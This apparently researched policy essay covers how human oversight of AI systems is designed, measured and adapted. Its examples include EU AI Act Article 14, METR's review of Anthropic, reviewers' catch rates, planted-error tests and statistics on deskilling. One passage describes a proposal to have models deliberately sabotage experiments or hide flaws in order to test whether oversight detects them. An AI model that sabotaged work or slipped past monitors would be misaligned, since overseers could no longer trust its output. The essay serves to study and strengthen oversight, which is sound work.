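# Keeping AI oversight suitable as reviewers' competence and political conditions change

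## What an oversight design assumes about its reviewers and its government

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or milder, so a person's presence alone does not show that oversight is effective. It also warns that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for harm without the means to prevent it.

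An oversight design specifies who reviews an AI system or its developer, what information and powers those reviewers have, and how the design itself can be changed. Its designers assume that the reviewers will have a certain level of skill and that the government will be willing, to some degree, to let them work. Reviewers and governments change, but the written rules stay the same until someone rewrites them.

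### The parts of a design

An oversight design specifies who the reviewers are, what they see, when they may intervene, who appoints them, and who may change the rules. A reviewer is a person or body, from a single clerk to an institute with laboratories, that checks an AI system or its outputs and can object or intervene.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, know enough to see the risk and how to address it, have the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and want to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may need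 only the freedom to disregard the software's recommendation.

Small details determine whether the conditions hold. A judge who sees a high risk score before weighing the case will tend to notice the facts that fit the score, so a designer has to decide when reviewers see the AI's answer as well as whether they see it. Requiring reviewers to file a report after every override can make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also discourage them from overriding doubtful outputs. If a stop button does not work or nobody considers a reviewer's objection, the reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

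Reviewer competence is how well reviewers tell bad AI outputs or systems from good ones, given their skill, time and tools. Where decisions are clearly right or wrong, two rates describe it. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reviewers correct. The wrongful-overturn rate is the share of its right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. A designer needs both rates, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch every error but also make every right decision wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, is a well-known threat to the catch rate.

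A skilled, alert and well-equipped reviewer can still have bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. An oversight design therefore also depends on political conditions: who appoints, funds and instructs the reviewers, what those people want, and how far law and public opinion restrain them. A designer who gives reviewers wide powers is trusting both their skill and the aims of whoever chooses them.

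### A clerk, an institute and a law

A clerk in a benefits agency might check an AI's decisions on claims. The clerk sees the claimant's file and the AI's answer, and may reverse a decision before it takes effect. The agency's managers hire the clerk, can rewrite the clerk's instructions in an afternoon, and decide how many cases the clerk must review each day. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward accepting AI outputs quickly over examining them critically.

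An institute that tests models reviews the AI system itself or the company that builds it. One example is METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, profiled in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks assessing how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, using confidential research, interviews and performance data from unreleased models. METR could publish what it learned but had no power to stop anything, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that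 redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

A reviewer that can publish its findings still has real power. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, coarse staff survey. But nobody appoints METR, and developers don't have to give it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes its access as a matter of company policy, while requirements for independent audits slowly take shape in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers supply the access and model use it needs. A government institute, such as the one in the US Department of Commerce, depends instead on political appointees.

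The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's provision on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. Providers, the firms that supply a high-risk system, must deliver it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, distinguishes these duties from those of deployers, the organisations that use the system, and from the rights and duties of supervisory authorities. Recital 73, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers should, where appropriate, have the necessary competence. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, so a deployer could satisfy its wording with reviewers who have all the controls they need but seldom find an error.

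The same article also assumes some trust in government. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Union or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A drafter who trusts the authorities would see this as a sensible exception for urgent work, but it also means the safeguard can be removed where the state itself uses the system.

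The levels depend on one another. Gaube and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. The radiologist cannot retrain the model but can report a pattern of errors to the designer. If the radiologist has no way to do so, the hospital may correct the same error patient by patient for years.

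### Three changes that can unsettle a design

Reviewers' skill can fall or rise. Using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it, because they hand over the thinking, practise less, and lose feedback on their own judgment. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma. Training with deliberate system errors can help reviewers recognise such errors later, although Sterz and colleagues report that research finds inconsistent benefits. A designer therefore cannot assume that experience with a system makes its reviewers better, and needs experiments or audits to learn whether their skill is improving or declining.

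The AI can also improve while its reviewers stay the same. Fewer errors should mean less harm, but a reliable system makes automation bias more likely, because it becomes rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Sterz and colleagues note that a long spell without bad consequences may lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The errors that remain may also be hard to catch. Testing institutes face a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

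METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) quotes METR's caution that the true factor could well be closer to 1.5 or 2.5. METR also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the following year, according to CNA's article of the same title. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-specified tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, and that data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies show far weaker abilities than the benchmarks suggest. He is criticizing METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and he uses little if any Anthropic data,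 but his objection also applies to any estimate based on such tasks. METR's estimate gives the head of a benefits agency reason to expect the AI to change between one review of the rules and the next, but it does not forecast the error rate on benefit claims.

Finally, the people who appoint the reviewers can change. Political turnover occurs when a new government with different aims takes over an oversight body or procedure. Even if the statute and the reviewers' competence stay the same, a new minister may fill vacancies with allies, reduce the budget or issue new instructions. Private arrangements carry a similar risk, because a new board can withdraw access that the old one granted.

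These changes can have the same effect on the figures. If a team's catch rate drops, the clerks may have lost practice, the AI's remaining errors may have become subtler, or new managers may have raised the daily quota. Retraining helps with lost practice and better tools may help with subtle errors, but neither does much when managers want fewer reversals.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who disagree over whether oversight should be fixed often mean different things by "fixed". Some mean that the rules should stay the same, so that a clerk must review every refusal of benefits both now and in ten years. Others mean that the aim should stay the same while the rules can change. The law might keep the aim that nobody should lose benefits through an error a person could have corrected, but let officials decide how much review that takes and who does it. Still others mean that the procedure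 for changing the rules should stay the same. For example, only parliament might be allowed to change them, and only after a published evaluation.

One law can combine all of these. Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, so the measures can change while the aim stays the same. Dates set in the law can change too. The duties in Article 14 were originally due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* now gives 2 December 2027 for one group of these systems and 2 August 2028 for another.

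Adaptive regulation is the general term for rules that include their own means of monitoring, review and amendment. A review clause requires someone to reassess a rule by a set date or after a specified event, while the rule stays in force. A sunset clause makes a rule or body lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. The difference matters most when politicians cannot agree, because a rule with a sunset clause then lapses while one with a review clause continues. In the EU, the European Commission can use a delegated act to change non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure.

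People want fixed rules largely because they distrust whoever will change them. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe the reaction when the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, which had not yet come into full force. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move, and groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that it could undermine hard-won protections. Fixed rules also let developers plan ahead, and they give a clerk something to point to when a superior asks for an improper decision. These arguments hold even if better rules are possible, as long as the likely revisions would be worse.

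The case for adaptable rules is that lawmakers know too little about AI to be sure which dangers matter, so rules fixed today may guard against the wrong one. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser give the example of early steam trains, when the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far more dangerous pressure vessels, which exploded. Waiting for certainty doesn't solve the problem, because inaction also shapes how the technology develops. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and adjust it as they learn, although institutions tend to prefer stability. METR's estimate gives this some support, since a test that suits one year's models may be too easy for the next. But they argue from analogy and general reasoning, without comparing how flexible and rigid regimes have performed,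 and they make their main point while expressly setting aside politics, which is what defenders of fixed rules worry about.

### What to record at the start

Nobody can later show that a design has gone out of date unless its makers wrote down the conditions they built it for. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for doing so, with entries for reviewers' abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions, and for the limits on the organisation around them. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A designer who wants something shorter can record six conditions, each with its date and the method or document behind it:

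- Reviewer skill: the catch rate and wrongful-overturn rate on cases with known answers, and the reviewers' training.
- Workload: cases per reviewer per day, minutes per case, and any target for speed.
- AI error rate: the overall figure and the figure for each kind of case, because an average can hide a great deal. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and in 25% of those that involve writing code for running and serving models.
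- Independence: who hires, pays and can dismiss the reviewers, who controls their access, and who may edit their findings.
- Budget: its size, its source, and the date by which someone has to renew it.
- Legal power to stop a system: who holds it, on what grounds, how quickly it takes effect, and whether anyone has ever used it.

### An invented benefits agency

In this example with invented numbers, an agency uses an AI to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. At first, the human reviewers who check its decisions catch 80% of its errors and wrongly overturn 0.5% of its correct decisions. Some years later, they catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct decisions, although the number of claims, the AI's error rate and the agency's written rules have not changed. The reviewers may be out of practice, hurrying to meet a new quota, or following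 the wishes of a government that did not write the rules.

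## Measuring reviewers' competence and bias over time

Managers at the invented benefits agency would not notice their reviewers' catch rate falling from 80% to 40%. Their records show how many of the AI's decisions the reviewers reversed, but not which decisions were wrong in the first place. The AI makes 5,000 errors a year in 100,000 claims, and the rates in the example give these yearly figures:

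| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that reviewers correct | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| AI errors that reviewers miss | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers make wrong | 475 | 2,850 |
| Reversals in the agency's records | 4,475 | 4,850 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 1,475 | 5,850 |

The agency would now make fewer mistakes without reviewers, since the AI alone gets 5,000 claims wrong. But the reviewers look a little more active than before, because the number of reversals rises slightly.

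The EDPS (2025), the data-protection authority for EU institutions, also judges oversight by its effect on outcomes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, because oversight without such assessment could make matters worse for the people affected. To make that assessment, the agency needs cases whose right answers it already knows.

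### Planting errors

The most direct method is to plant test cases in the reviewers' ordinary queue. Staff collect closed claims whose correct decision is settled, for instance because several experienced officers reached it independently. They then attach a wrong AI decision to some of these claims and a correct one to the rest. The reviewers know the agency runs tests, but not which claims are tests. The software does not carry out decisions on test claims, so nobody's benefits change.

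The planted errors give the catch rate, and the planted correct decisions give the wrongful-overturn rate. If the test contained only errors, a reviewer who recognised the planted claims could get a perfect score by reversing them all.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes, and their difficulty should stay the same from round to round. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in six short programming tasks, and participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. If an agency used easy errors one year and hard ones the next, its catch rate would fall even though its reviewers had not changed. The agency can avoid this by giving each half of its reviewers a different set of cases, then swapping the sets in the next round.

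The AI's errors will change as its developer updates it, so an old set of cases gradually becomes less relevant. The agency can keep a common core of cases to compare reviewers over time and add a fresh set based on the AI's recent errors. It should report the two results separately. If reviewers do as well as ever on the core but worse on the fresh set, the errors have probably become harder to spot.

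The same method works for reviewers who oversee AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies instruct a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, then report the percentage of these actions their oversight systems detect. To prevent real damage, a company would have to run the test in a closed copy of its research environment, which would make the test less realistic. The result also wouldn't show how often a model attempts sabotage without being told to.

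### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. A score of 75 the following year would therefore be very weak evidence that they had become worse.

To plan a test, the agency must decide how large a fall it wants to detect. Let *p*₁ be the old catch rate and *p*₂ the new one. The number of planted errors needed in each round is approximately

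*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 planted errors in each round.

The number of planted errors needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 per round, while detecting a drop to 60% takes about 80. Two dozen would usually reveal the invented agency's collapse to 40%. A small office can therefore find out with few planted errors whether its reviewers have stopped working properly, but it has to pool several rounds to detect a slow decline. For an agency with 100,000 claims a year, 290 planted errors are only about one claim in 345.

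Wrongful overturns are rarer, so they need a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 3% takes about 430 correct decisions in each round.

These figures assume that each result is independent, which is not quite true when one careless reviewer handles many of the test cases. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of test cases per reviewer and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With five cases per reviewer and a *ρ* of 0.05, the agency needs about 350 planted errors instead of 290. It is better to spread the test cases across many reviewers, with a few each.

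An average catch rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose four-fifths of claimants are citizens and the rest are foreign nationals. If reviewers caught 85% of the errors that affect citizens but only 60% of those that affect foreign nationals, their overall catch rate would still be 80%. The agency needs about 290 planted errors per group to distinguish a catch rate of 80% in one group from 70% in another. It needs about 540 per group in each round to detect that a ten-point gap has opened since the last round, because that comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

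Matched files make such comparisons fairer. Staff prepare two versions of the same claim that differ in only one detail, such as the claimant's nationality, and give them to different reviewers. They should also record whether each wrongful overturn changed an approval to a refusal or a refusal to an approval. If nearly all of them changed approvals to refusals, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause, and managers' instructions or reviewers' prejudice become more likely.

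### Second decisions and decisions without the AI

Planted errors can only be as realistic as their writers can make them, so the agency can check its result against a random sample of ordinary claims. A second officer decides these claims again without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, and a panel settles any disagreements.

This method uses the AI's real errors, but it takes far more work. Because the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, the agency would have to re-decide roughly 5,800 claims to find 290 errors. The panel is necessary because second officers make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagreed with 2% of the AI's correct decisions, more than a quarter of the apparent AI errors would be the officers' mistakes.

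Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to identify the unbiased outcome of many oversight decisions, and therefore to prove that automation bias affected them. When decisions have no settled answer, an agency can't calculate a true catch rate, but it can still measure how often reviewers agree and whether they treat matched files alike.

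Comparing reviewers with and without an AI's advice shows how the advice affects their judgment. Medicine has many such comparisons. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one in 59.1% of patients with an AI system's help and in 46.6% without it.

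The comparison should also include the AI on its own. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The model's own score shows that the doctors were failing to use good advice, which could not be seen by comparing only the two groups of doctors.

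### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers asked 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, some with AI advice and some without.

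The applicants were 528 members of the public. In one task they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In another they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

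Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. Those in hiring tried to pick the person who would do more sums, and those in lending tried to pick the person who would repay more. The professionals' own pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair AI and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

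The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. They didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice.

This independence did not improve their choices. Lenders recovered an average of 109 units without AI, 110 with the generic AI and 107 with the fair one. If they had always followed the advice, they would have recovered about 120 with the generic AI and 115 with the fair one. The hiring results were similar. But the researchers trained and checked their models on the same 528 applicants, so the benefit of following the AI may look larger than it would with new applicants.

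When deciding alone, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the experiment's conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI also replaced the bias against men with a bias against women. The more detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds this reversal among male professionals, and finds that the shift against Italians was greater among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when deciding alone.

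An analyst can detect the bias only by comparing outcomes for each group of applicants, and can detect part of it only by also separating the reviewers by gender and nationality. A manager who looked only at how often staff followed the AI would have seen them disagree with it freely, and might have concluded that the AI's bias did no harm. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with an AI as without one.

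The experiment is a limited guide to a real agency. Adding numbers is not much like a job. Each professional also took part only once and did not learn how the chosen applicants had done, so the results cannot show whether bias grows or fades with use. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. If that is typical, a change of management could alter a team's bias without changing its skill.

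### Too much trust and too little

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Much of the medical evidence suggests automation bias instead. In the studies that Sánchez reviews, people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits.

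The findings are compatible, because the same team can reject good advice and accept bad advice. An agency can measure both tendencies with the same planted claims. It gives some reviewers a claim with a wrong AI answer and others the same claim with no AI answer. If 90% decide correctly alone but only 60% do so after seeing the wrong answer, the difference of 30 percentage points measures automation bias. Repeating the comparison with correct AI answers shows how much good advice the reviewers reject.

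Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier find little explanation for this in the Act's legislative history and criticise how the Act divides responsibility for the bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of it, but it arises in the deployer's workplace. Awareness may not be enough, as the doctors with AI training illustrate. The deployer also has the queue, staff and records needed for a test.

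### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the error

People who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, often misjudge the quality of their own oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic test fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which passed the test. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

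They distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. The researchers asked for ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, running it on their own examples or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

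Participants' confidence barely changed with their results. It averaged 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first half of the session and 4.09 in the second, while the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave when they missed a silent defect, 34 were a 4 or 5.

Participants did more than run the automatic test in 65 of the 71 attempts at silent-defect tasks that had usable results. In 40 they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 they understood what that evidence meant. They fixed 28 defects, two of them by other means.

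In one task, the agent had to write a program that adds up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges could reveal the error. To catch it, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. An agency that recorded only whether reviewers had run a check would have counted nearly all of these attempts as oversight.

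Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful than ratings of confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect. Someone who always gave high ratings was no more thorough than someone who always gave low ones. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

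Programming skill was a better predictor. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes skill is an observational study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, which *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published in 2025. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI system and some after. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

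The study compares two periods and has no group of similar doctors who never used the AI, so other changes between the periods, such as in the patients, their reasons for having the examination or the doctors' workload, may have affected the result. It also does not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. Fewer detections might therefore mean either less skill or fewer adenomas. Sánchez classes such findings as a "signal", a reason for further research, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting these effects are.

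*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more deliberate test of the question in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, and adjusted for differences between patients.

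The seven inexperienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using the AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the rates before and after did not differ significantly. The six experienced doctors found them in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the same three phases. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

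This counts against a large loss but does not rule out a small one. The 95% interval for all 13 doctors runs from roughly a four-point fall to a two-point rise. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Norwegian count may also miss a decline in finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, because it would leave out most of them. AI helped doctors find adenomas of this size in an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes.

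The evidence is thinner for programmers. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. This is one person's impression, and the experiment lasted a single session, so it cannot show how months of reliance affect the same people.

These studies make skill loss plausible but don't provide a rate that an agency could apply to its own reviewers. The agency has to measure its reviewers' skill itself, and the Norwegian design is a good model. At regular intervals, reviewers decide a set of claims without any AI answer, and the agency compares each person's results with their earlier ones. If it also tests similar staff who don't use the AI, it can separate the AI's effect from changes that affect everyone.

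### Feedback and recovery

Feedback may improve detection quickly. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood more of what they found. Their confidence remained as poor a guide to their performance as before.

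With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 16–44% for the first half and 36–67% for the second. The improvement remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. But everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some or all of the improvement.

The benefit of a single warning may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. If it holds up, one training day a year with dramatic examples of AI failure would do little for a reviewer who then sees hundreds of correct decisions.

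Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The centre's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving people data on their performance and possible biases. Planted errors provide such data with little extra work, because the agency already knows the correct answers. Once it has explained a case to reviewers, it cannot reuse that case as a test, so it needs separate sets of cases for teaching and measurement.

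None of these studies followed people whose skill had fallen and then recovered. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss to recover from, and the programmers improved within one session. An agency that relied on feedback alone to restore its reviewers' skill would therefore be experimenting, and it should test them again afterwards.

### The oversight gap

Oversight can become insufficient even when the catch rate is stable, because the amount of oversight an agency needs can grow. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed, or oversight demand, and the oversight people achieve. They developed the idea for companies that automate their own AI research, where AI agents could produce code and experiments faster than people can review them.

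Chan and colleagues do not give the gap a unit, but the benefits agency could choose one. Suppose it decides that reviewers may miss no more than 1,000 AI errors a year. At the start they miss 1,000 of the 5,000, so there is no gap. In the later period they miss 3,000, so the gap is 2,000 errors. The gap could also open even if the reviewers did not get worse. If the number of claims doubled and they still caught 80% of the errors, they would miss 2,000, and the gap would be 1,000.

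Records of working time are a poor substitute for such a figure. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their hours, but they note that time does not reliably indicate quality or capture mental effort. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing a defect they had already found, so requiring reviewers to spend 11 minutes on each claim would not necessarily produce the same catch rate.

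Errors discovered later are more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies label the work AI produces, record what kind of human review it received, and track which defects are found, how serious they are and how long they took to find. An agency could track successful appeals in the same way. But undetected errors would look like good decisions in these records. Claimants who wrongly receive money seldom appeal, and some who wrongly lose it don't know that they can.

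Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight people achieve from oversight capacity, which is what they could achieve with their expertise and resources. An agency can explore this difference by giving reviewers the same kinds of planted errors twice, once in their normal queue and once in a quiet room with no time limit. If reviewers catch 40% in the queue and 80% in the quiet room, they still have the skill, and the lower rate is more likely due to the quota, the software or the managers' wishes. If they catch 40% in both places and also miss errors from the unchanged core set, they have probably lost skill.

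## Matching reviewers' powers to their competence and loyalty

An agency whose reviewers have become less competent can retrain them, but in the meantime it must decide what they may still do. At the invented benefits agency, 5,000 decisions a year are wrong if nobody reviews the AI. Full review by skilled reviewers reduces that to 1,475, while full review by the weaker ones raises it to 5,850. The agency also has options between full review and none.

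### Reviewing only the doubtful claims

Suppose the software flags 10,000 claims as doubtful, perhaps because documents in the file conflict, and these claims contain 3,000 of the AI's 5,000 errors. If reviewers check only flagged claims, the other 2,000 errors remain. Skilled reviewers miss 600 of the flagged errors and wrongly change 35 of the 7,000 correct decisions they check, which leaves 2,635 wrong decisions. Weaker reviewers miss 1,800 and wrongly change 210, which leaves 4,010.

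Skilled reviewers should therefore check every claim, while weaker ones should check only the flagged claims. A law requiring a person to check every claim would work well at first, but once the reviewers were weaker, it would cause 1,840 more wrong decisions a year than checking only flagged claims. As long as the reviewers were skilled, a law limiting review to flagged claims would cause 1,160 more wrong decisions a year than checking every claim.

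The agency can also change what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. Suppose the weaker reviewers still check every claim but can only refer doubtful decisions to a small skilled team. They would refer 4,850 claims, including 2,000 that the AI got wrong. The team would correct 1,600 of those and wrongly change about 14 correct decisions, leaving 3,414 wrong decisions. This assumes that the team does as well on referred claims as on ordinary ones, although claims that confused one reviewer may well confuse another. If the team had time to check all 10,000 flagged claims itself, it would leave 2,635 wrong decisions.

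### The break-even rule

A general rule shows when review reduces the number of wrong decisions. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *w* their wrongful-overturn rate. For each claim they check, reviewers remove *cp* wrong decisions on average and create *w*(1 − *p*) new ones. Review therefore helps when *cp* is greater than *w*(1 − *p*), or

*c* / *w* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

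When the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, the right-hand side is 19. The skilled reviewers pass with a ratio of 160 (80% divided by 0.5%), but the weaker reviewers fail with a ratio of 13.3 (40% divided by 3%).

The rule also explains the results for flagged claims. The AI is wrong in 30% of them, so reviewers need a ratio of only 2.3. It is wrong in 2.2% of the other 90,000 claims, where reviewers need a ratio of 44. Weaker reviewers help with flagged claims and do harm with the rest, so an agency should apply the rule to each kind of claim separately.

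If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the required ratio rises to 99, so a better AI can make the same reviewers harmful. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who catch 50% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions will correct 2,500 decisions a year and spoil 950. When it is wrong 1% of the time, they will correct 500 and spoil 990. Even the agency's original skilled reviewers would do more harm than good if the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, because the required ratio would then be 199.

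The reviewers' rates would probably change too. People who trust a better AI may overturn fewer of its correct decisions but also miss more of its errors. The agency therefore has to measure both rates again after each major update, using a large test. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2 of 430 correct decisions, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.7%. With a catch rate of 80%, the ratio of catch rate to wrongful overturn rate could then be as low as 48 or higher than 1,000. Such a test would show that reviewers help at an AI error rate of 5%, but not whether they help at 1%.

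Reviewers also give some protection against a sudden failure of the AI. Suppose a faulty update raises its error rate to 15% for a year. Without review, the agency would make 15,000 wrong decisions. Weaker reviewers who check everything would reduce this by 3,450, to 11,550, but in a normal year they add 850 errors. Compared with no review, they would be worth keeping if such failures happened in more than about one year in five. The agency could get much of the same protection with less work by having staff re-decide a small random sample of claims every week, which would reveal a jump in errors.

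### When one mistake costs more than another

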